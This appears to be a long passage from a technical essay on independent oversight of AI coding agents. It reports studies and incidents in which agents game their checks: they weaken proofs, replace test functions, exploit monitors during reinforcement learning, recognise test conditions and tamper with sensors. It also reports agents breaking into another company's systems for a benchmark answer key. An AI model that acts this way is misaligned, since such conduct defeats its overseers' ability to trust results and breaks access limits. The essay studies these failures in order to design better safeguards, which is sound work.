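L3M is designed to keep the list of routes short enough to reason about. Each agent has a *grant*, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the harness turns the grant into tokens, for example one for certain folders and another for certain websites. A tool cannot make a call without the matching token. When one agent starts another, the new agent's grant must fit within its parent's. The whole system is written in Lean, so a change that breaks a proved property does not compile.

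But an agent that works on L3M's own source code can also edit the property to be proved, as Eisenach and colleagues point out. It can substitute a weaker theorem or add a convenient assumption to the original, and either change may make the proof easy. The code still compiles and the agent appears to have succeeded, much as the routing agent could appear to succeed by raising the permitted excess from 2% to 5%. They conclude that someone other than the optimiser must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. In L3M this means putting both under a separate grant and judging every candidate against them, including the assumptions behind its proofs. This is a design requirement, and they report no experiment in which an agent tried to get round it.

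The machine-checked guarantees in L3M cover individual checks. One theorem states that no agent can issue a grant to itself. Another states that, under the default settings, the harness always reviews a call if it could not undo the call's effects and no token limits them. A third states that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders, but it covers only the path's text. A path that looks harmless can contain a link to somewhere else, which ordinary code has to catch when the program runs.

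Other protections have no proof behind them. L3M relies on its build process to stop agents from forging tokens. Its security also depends on trusting Lean itself, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code and the company that supplies the language model. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks add up to a secure system, but they have not proved it, and they state that no theorem covers a whole session. By the 1972 standard, they have verified important parts of a monitor but not the whole monitor.

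One feature of L3M is a small version of the dependency test. Before an agent can run certain build instructions, a human has to approve them. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of the instructions, the files they include and the scripts they call. If the agent later edits any of these, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses. If the hash covered only the main file, the agent could change the scripts without losing approval.

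For now, a company that closes routes to its overseer by removing the command line should expect its agent to get less done. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents with a command line and no review solved 41.7% of the tasks. Agents solved 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects either could be undone by the harness or were limited by a token. L3M is a first version that nobody has tuned for performance, so the gap may shrink.

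### Changing an overseer by training and selection

An optimiser can also change an overseer without editing any of its settings. Suppose the delivery company adds a small learned model to the test suite to predict whether a driver could follow a route, and retrains it every month on the routes that passed. Any bad route that passes becomes a training example of a good one. The agent's output therefore changes the training data, which changes the overseer's parameters, and the company set up every step on purpose.

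Replacing overseers can do the same. Imagine that the company uses one test suite at a time and replaces it when it blocks too many releases. Half the suites it installs are strict and half are lenient. In any month, a strict suite has a one in two chance of being replaced and a lenient one has a one in ten chance. Strict suites then last two months on average and lenient ones last ten, so in the long run a strict suite is in charge for only

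$$\frac{2}{2 + 10} = \frac{1}{6}$$

of the time. The numbers are invented, but any rule that removes overseers for rejecting too much will push in this direction, even if nobody wants a lenient suite. Iacob and colleagues avoid the problem in their evolving evaluators by choosing replacements on a fixed set of labelled cases.

The best evidence on training pressure comes from the reverse arrangement, in which the overseer stays fixed and the model adapts to it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning, which means generating answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. They left a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran its tests. Using the loophole is a form of *reward hacking*,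 or getting a high score without doing the task. A monitor looked for hacks and penalised them. They tried two kinds of monitor and repeated each experiment ten times, and most runs still ended in reward hacking.

One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal numbers as the model processes text. Training can change those numbers. The model first learned to produce hacks that the probe already misjudged. Later its internal numbers shifted too, until the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they would have been for the same text with the original model's numbers. The probe itself was unchanged, but the optimiser had changed its scores, which the definition at the start of this section forbids.

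The other monitor was a much larger language model that judged only the text of each answer. It fits the definition, because training changed only the answers. Its accuracy still fell by 43% in the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined most closely. They then gave the same answers to three other judges that had played no part in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by between 30% and 34%. The hacks had begun to include more explanations and more printed test results, although each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. An overseer that nobody can edit may still become unreliable if a training process keeps searching for answers that the overseer misjudges.

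A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did as well as the real monitors or better, even when the real ones had started out more accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn to exploit. The researchers estimate that, with the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the model did better by trying to solve the problem.

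They also tried dropping the flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This is selection, and its weakness is that the hacks left in training are the ones the monitor missed. It made no difference for judges, while for probes it prevented the shift in the model's internal numbers, but the model still learned to hack.

Training against a monitor can sometimes work. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. An ordinary judge did not reduce the inventions, but a stronger and more sensitive one stopped them completely. Training the monitor on the optimiser's output can also help. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs, and it prevented hacking in every repeat of those runs. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, although the model's internal numbers still shifted. The experimenters knew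 exactly which answers were hacks, whereas the delivery company's learned model can use only the suite's own verdicts. All these results come from one small model and loopholes that the experimenters understood in advance.

### Whether the agent may read the tests

An agent can cheat by reading the tests as well as by editing them, and experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that reading matters a good deal. They compared agents that could read and edit the tests, agents that could only read them, and agents that could not see them. Read-only access stopped the editing, and it worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing to cheat. It did not stop other methods, such as recognising a particular test. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing.

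Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, honest versions of the tasks, while read-only access restored most of the lost performance. This is unsurprising, because programmers often use tests to work out what a vague instruction means. A company can get some of the benefits of both hiding and showing tests by giving the agent one set to read and keeping another for the gate, as Guo and colleagues do with their hidden audit.

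The search for chains should then cover reading as well as writing, and it may need to extend beyond the company's own computers. Wong and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. If the routing problems came from a public collection, or a contractor keeps a copy, restricting access to the company's own server does not hide them.

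Secrecy gives much less protection against a training process. The model in Wong and colleagues' experiments never had access to the probe's parameters or the judge's instructions. Over hundreds of training steps, it learned from the penalties alone what each monitor would miss.

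## No shared state: separate processes that make the same mistakes

Suppose the delivery company tests each new version of the routing program and also has a second copy of the coding agent's model review the code. The copy runs as a separate process on the sealed server. It starts every review with an empty conversation and sees only the new code, and the agent can't write to anything the reviewer uses. But both copies learned to program from the same data. If the agent leaves out the time drivers need to unload, the reviewer may well miss the omission.

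"Shared state" here includes both *mutable state* and a *common origin*. Mutable state, such as conversation history, memory files and caches of earlier verdicts, changes while the system runs, and the agent can influence the overseer through it, deliberately or not. A common origin is something like the same weights, training data or tools. These are usually fixed before the agent starts work, so the agent can't use them to pass anything to the overseer, but they can lead both to make the same mistake. Emptying the conversation removes mutable state but not the common origin.

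### What a fresh conversation changes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the conversation affects a model's ratings when the weights stay the same. Ten models rated actions, such as code patches, for correctness or risk. A model rated the same action either in the conversation where it had just produced it or in a fresh one.

In one set of coding tasks, a model rating patches in a fresh conversation scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating came in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the cause seems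 to be the conversation itself. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably help.

Konstantinou and colleagues' results on self-written tests, described earlier, also favoured a fresh session. Song (2026) found a less clear benefit in *Cross-Context Review*. A model reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that match a planted error. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference from 28.6% could easily be chance. A fresh session is so easy to start that it is probably worth using anyway.

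### Where a second copy falls short

The company's reviewer has its own process and conversation, and the agent has no write access to it. It also passes the editability test, unless the company retrains it on the agent's accepted work. But it does not meet the full definition of process separation, which rules out any shared state. The reviewer and the agent have the same weights and training data, and may also use the same tools, such as a function that looks up travel times.

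A second copy can still be useful. A language model's output is partly random, so one copy may catch a slip that the other happened to make, such as a mistyped variable name. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from what both copies learned.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares these cases using 37 models and nine sets of problems. One model solves a problem repeatedly until another accepts an answer. The *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that would be correct without checking. If a model is right 60% of the time and its accepted answers are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points.

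Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. The strongest models in the study gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those models already check themselves as they work. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

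### Two checkers that each miss one fault in ten

Say the agent checks each version before submitting it, the reviewer checks it again, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 10% of the faults that the agent missed, so 1% of all faults get past both.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a false belief about unloading, accounts for 5 of each checker's 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 faults, both miss the same 50. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950, and if those misses are independent, they overlap on 50 × 50 / 950, or about 2.6 faults. Altogether about 52.6 faults in 1,000 get past both, which is 5.3%. In general, if each checker misses a share $m$ of faults and a common cause accounts for a share $c$, the share that both miss is

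$$c + \frac{(m-c)^2}{1-c}.$$

The pair now misses five times as many faults, although neither checker has become worse. Adding a third copy with the same false belief lowers the miss rate only to 5.01%, and adding more copies can never bring it below 5%. Three independent checkers would miss 0.1% of faults.

A few percentage points matter when an agent works every night. If it writes twenty faulty versions over several months, the chance that at least one gets past both checkers is 18% if their misses are independent and 66% if they share the common cause. Even the higher figure may be too low, because it assumes that faults arrive at random. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model learned during training to exploit one judge's mistakes, and the resulting answers also fooled three judges that had played no part in the training.

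### Programs by separate programmers

Engineers were trying to build programs that make independent mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that a majority of them produce. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight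 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million further tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

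Programs from different universities also shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these possibilities. One resulting program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

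Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming was less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless, and they limited this conclusion to the one small application they tested. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Cost also used to limit the method, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of them failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with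 an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs still helped, although it can't correct a mistake that two of them share. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, and a group of three failed in 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

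### How alike language models' mistakes are

To compare models fairly, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

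Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they were independent, they would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. With the common cause they agree on about 90.5%, which gives a CAPA of (0.905 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.47. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model is to give each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

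Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which has known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. This correlation does not establish that similarity caused the generous marks.

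Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

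Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

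In that experiment the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping, found that 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6 votes.

### Judges and their relatives

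There is weaker evidence that judges favour text from related models, a bias that is hard to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four model families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. The Qwen judge looked very biased at first, mostly because Qwen's answers were good and every judge rated them highly. The paper therefore compared the judges' support for Qwen's answers, which was 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Much of this advantage seems to come from familiarity, because text from their own family was easier for judges to predict.

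*CAREBench* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were modestly lenient towards related models. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in the three families it tested, and in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) two of six judges were biased against their own family. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a judge with the same weights as the model that wrote the text and found no favouritism. The bias depends on the task and the models. For the delivery company, overlapping mistakes are probably the bigger worry, because they occur even when a judge has no preference.

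### Whether another organisation helps

The company might instead hire an outside firm to do the review. The reviewer would then have a different employer, but the firm may well use the same model as the coding agent, or check routes against the same travel-time table. Even a firm with its own model may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair.

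Training data can create such a connection. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text generated by the judge itself, its parent model or another model in its family. If one developer trains its model on another's output, the two models may have a common origin that would not appear on an organisation chart.

Still, changing the model family usually helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, two judges from the same family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as about 1.5.

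*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the second copy directly, using the same 150 planted errors as before. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the material. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did almost as well as the mixed pair. The study was also small, and nobody checked its automatic matching by hand.

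A single organisation can get the same benefit without hiring anyone. The delivery company could combine a language model from another family with an ordinary program that adds up driving and unloading times, and ask a driver to look at a few routes each week. The company would run all three checks, but their weaknesses would be quite different. Software engineers call this technical independence and distinguish it from managerial and financial independence.

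### What a dissimilar checker costs

A checker that makes different mistakes can be the better choice even if it makes more of them. If the agent misses 10% of faults and a fully independent reviewer misses 20%, 2% get past both, compared with 5.3% for the two similar checkers. The independent reviewer could miss as many as 52% of faults before the similar pair did better.

But real reviewers are never fully independent, and a gate that lets either checker reject a version also rejects more good ones. Suppose each checker wrongly rejects 10% of good versions. Two independent checkers together reject 19%. If their false alarms overlap as much as the misses in the earlier example, they reject only 14.7%. Pairing one of these checkers with an independent reviewer that has a 20% false alarm rate raises the total to 28%, and an engineer who has to investigate that many false alarms may start to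 ignore them.

In Song's experiment, a cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a fresh copy of Claude. The copy scored highest on code, but all the reviewers from other companies did better than Claude on the tutorials. Outside reviewers also wrongly reported that some tools or features did not exist, apparently because they had never come across them.

The way the gate combines verdicts also matters. Kohli used majority voting, and on one set of questions the full panel was right only 77.7% of the time, while its best judge was right 84.2% of the time, because weaker judges that made similar mistakes outvoted it. If any checker can reject a version, a weak checker can't outvote a strong one, but each of its false alarms blocks a good version. A panel can still do better than its best member, as the one in *SynthAVE* did.

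Good checkers that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same. But Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking the work of other model families, though they gained less from checking their own. All three studies used models that are now at least a year old, so the results may differ for newer ones.

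The company can measure the overlap between its own checkers by planting 300 faults in old versions of the routing program and counting how many get past both. It should expect about 3 if the misses are independent and about 16 if they overlap as in the example. Planted faults may be easier to find than the agent's real ones, so a low count is only mildly reassuring. This kind of test is infeasible for software that must almost never fail, such as an aircraft's controls. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

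## Evidence from the environment instead of the optimiser's reports

Suppose the delivery company has blocked every way its coding agent could change the test suite. Each night, the suite now also reads the previous day's share of on-time deliveries from a file, and it rejects any new version of the routing program that lowers this share. But the routing program writes the file, and it counts a delivery as on time if the van was *due* to arrive on time. The recorded share therefore stays high even on a day when a closed bridge delays half the vans.

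The suite's verdict is a function $V(r)$ of the reading $r$ it receives. Protecting $V$ guarantees only that the same reading always leads to the same verdict, so an optimiser that can choose $r$ can get any verdict the suite can give. The earlier test for editability doesn't quite fit here, because it requires everything except the candidate to stay the same, and readings have to change when the world does. The test for readings should instead be whether they can change without a change in the world.

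### From the van to the server

*Environment-sourced data* are evidence that the overseer takes from the world rather than from the optimiser's reports. Checking whether a reading qualifies requires tracing it from the event to the overseer and identifying who could alter it at each step.

| Step | Who could alter the reading |
|---|---|
| A van reaches a customer | The driver, and the agent that planned the route |
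| A tracker records the van's position | The tracker's manufacturer, or anyone who can move or block it |
| Software logs a delivery once the van is within 50 metres | Whoever can change the 50-metre setting |
| A database stores the time | Anyone with write access to the database |
| A script calculates the share on time | The agent, if it maintains the script |

*One reading on its way from a delivery to the test suite.*

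Permissions can secure the last three steps. The first is harder to secure because planning routes is the agent's job. The agent could send each van past its customers' doors early in the morning and have the parcels delivered in the afternoon. The tracker would be accurate and the records unaltered, but the deliveries would look early. The agent has some influence over any reading that responds to its good work.

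### A judge with everything except the result

Park and Choi tested how much the source of an evaluator's evidence matters. They had an agent edit a sign-up website to get more visitors to register. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors would sign up, based on four features of the actual files: whether there was a clear sign-up button, the page size, the number of steps, and the text length. The agent's description of its work had no effect on the count.

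The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, but the evaluator varied. One evaluator accepted changes based on the agent's report. Another was a stronger language model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up count. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that might put visitors off. The last evaluator accepted a change only if the sign-up count went up. After a rejection, the website went back to the last accepted version.

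Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers on unconnected networks to keep the agent away from the count. Before every run, they placed a secret string on the simulator's network. They confirmed that the trusted host computer could fetch it and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They also scanned the agent's output in every cycle and never found the string.

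Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them.

| Evaluator's evidence | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful changes rejected | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Summary, files and changes | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
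| Sign-up count | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

*Results from Park and Choi, with sign-up counts averaged over three runs. The website started at 33.3.*

The bottom row has zeros because its evaluator accepts only increases. The middle row's percentages correspond to a judge that accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that did not. Its two error rates add up to about 78%, compared with an expected 100% for coin tosses. With only 18 decisions, it is hard to tell whether the judge did better than chance.

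The judge's reasons were sensible. It approved a redesigned opening section as clean and easy to use, but the section made the page larger and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but not how much visitors would mind it. Because it suspected broken links, it also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups.

When the agent's own report was enough evidence, the website often improved at first and then got worse. In one run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added customer praise and a second email box, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the agent's record showed six improvements in a row.

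Park and Choi also tested the judge on a task it should do well. They gave the agent five written requirements, such as a form with an email field, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Anyone could check these from the files, and the same judge made no mistakes. When changes were accepted on the agent's word alone, half of them still achieved nothing. So a judge that reads files well may be all the delivery company needs to check that every customer appears on a route, but it won't be enough to check whether drivers can find somewhere to park.

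The evaluator that used the sign-up count also gave the agent the numbers, which might have helped it to choose better edits. In three more runs, the agent learned only whether each change had been accepted. The final count averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122), compared with 113.0 (range 92 to 130) with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from accepting the right changes.

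This was a pilot with one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per evaluator. The size of the effect depends on the simulator, and a critic could say that Park and Choi built one in which attractive ideas fail. They reply that such failures are common in real online experiments, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas experts favour do not help. They also departed from their draft plan, which counted an accepted change as a failure only if it had exactly no effect. All three evaluators would have scored zero under that definition, because the bad changes they accepted did harm. The new definition makes more sense, but the switch is another reason to wait for the larger study they plan.

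The sign-up count also had a weakness. In one cycle, the agent removed email verification, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The experiment recorded this rejection as a mistake, although many website owners would have agreed with the judge.

### The car that recognised its test

The simulator always scored the files that visitors would receive. Many real overseers instead test a sample under special conditions, and an optimiser that recognises those conditions can pass without tampering with the instruments.

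Volkswagen, a company pursuing sales and emissions targets, cheated on US emissions tests for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust and relied on a laboratory test in which a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the models with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit.

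The EPA is a public regulator with its own management and budget, so it was external to Volkswagen in the organisational sense. The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what came out of the exhaust, and Volkswagen did not need to alter them. Its software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

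Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars, with portable instruments on board, on Californian motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Their report does not name the makes, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies the two worst performers as Volkswagens.

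On rollers in the California regulator's own laboratory, these two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the first exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the second by a factor of 5 to 20.

Testing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road ruled out many innocent explanations. The cars had no fault codes, and their engines were already warm for the road tests, when emissions should be lower than after a cold start. The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which suggests that a car could meet the limit outside the laboratory. But it also emitted about ten times the limit in the mountains, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

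The road tests had revealed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen disclosed the cause more than a year later, in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation. It admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for use only in certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The award for the university's project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

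Tracing a reading therefore also involves checking whether the optimiser can detect when the overseer is taking it. The routing program might recognise the suite's stored problems, or detect that the suite always runs at two in the morning.

### Interfering with the sensor

An optimiser that acts on the world may also be able to change what the instruments report. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this input tampering and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function, the program that turns observations into a score. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In another, an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds covers part of its camera lens with pictures of diamonds.

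They write an observation as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ describes how the sensor turns that state into an observation. Good work improves $S_t$. Tampering changes $\theta_t$ beyond the range its designers intended. For the delivery company, $S_t$ includes where the vans are, and $\theta_t$ includes the rule that counts a van as having arrived within 50 metres. If the agent raises this to 500 metres, that is tampering. Sending vans past the doors early exploits a bad measure but leaves $\theta_t$ alone, so protecting the sensor would not prevent it.

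Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram of causes and effects to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. The agent can have such a reason only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through $\theta_t$ to its reward. Checking for such a path is a formal version of tracing the reading. Like the search for chains of permissions, it can raise false alarms, because a path can exist without giving the agent a reason to tamper.

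Their analysis also points to a drawback of giving the overseer its own sensors. An agent that relies on the same camera as its overseer has some reason to keep the camera working. If the overseer has a separate camera, the agent loses no information it needs by corrupting it. Separate sensors still help catch mistakes that the agent and overseer would otherwise share, such as a wrong table of travel times. But the company would have to protect a second set of trackers more carefully than the set its agent uses to plan routes.

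### When the corrupted reading is the only one

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an agent could learn to recognise false reward readings. In its example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading. The robot can't tell from the reading alone whether showering is extremely valuable or the sensor is broken.

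They prove that this problem has no general solution. For any world in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is another that produces exactly the same readings but in which each true reward $R$ is replaced by $1 - R$. The agent has the same evidence in both worlds, so it acts the same in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. An agent can do better only if somebody makes an assumption about which readings to trust.

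Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the agent learns how good a situation is only while it is in that situation. The robot's only evidence about the shower is then the reading it gets there. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* data, or evidence about one situation gathered from another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

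"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation either from a viewpoint known to be safe or from more than $2q$ viewpoints, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. With $2q + 1$ viewpoints, at least $q + 1$ are correct, so the majority is right. Three viewpoints are therefore enough if at most one is corrupt. The proof also assumes that the agent can eventually reach all the viewpoints.

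The delivery company could ask the customer when the parcel came, compare the reply with the van's tracker and the driver's app, and accept whatever at least two of the three sources agree on. One false source would then not change the result. But if the tracker and the app both get their position from the driver's phone, they can both be wrong at once, as similar checkers can, and the company would reject the customer's correct answer.

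An overseer that learns from its data may penalise false data at first but eventually accept them if the agent supplies enough, as Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Making the overseer learn more slowly reduces this risk but also delays the correction of honest mistakes. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the overseer could withhold a high score until data from a trusted situation confirm it.

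Decoupled approval, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), applies the idea to single actions. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, which it samples separately. To see why this could help, suppose an honest action should score 1 and tampering should score 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback comes next. If the feedback is always about the action just taken, tampering scores 10 and the honest action scores 1.

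Now suppose the agent tampers 20% of the time and draws the action for feedback independently. The extra 10 points then add an average of 2 to the score of each kind of action. Honest work still scores higher, averaging 3 compared with 2 for tampering. This result depends on tampering raising all scores by the same amount. If the agent could raise only the scores for tampering, decoupling would not help.

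### A fact from outside, recorded inside

A measurement can originate outside the optimiser's control and still pass through the optimiser before it reaches the overseer. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which this happens. It can be used by organisations that find security flaws in other people's software. Such an organisation normally tells the software's maker first and gives it time to release a fix before publishing the details.

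Several AI agents propose each step, and a central component checks the proposals against a list of invariants. One invariant forbids publishing a flaw until the maker has released a fix, unless a deadline has passed or the flaw is already public. Sterling proves that the system can never reach a state that breaks an invariant, even if the agents make mistakes or act maliciously. The central component also logs every decision, and nothing can later change or remove an entry.

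Whether the maker has released a repair is a fact about the outside world, but the central component checks it in the disclosing organisation's own record, not on the maker's website. One of the organisation's agents follows the maker's code changes, release notes and security advisories, and updates that record.

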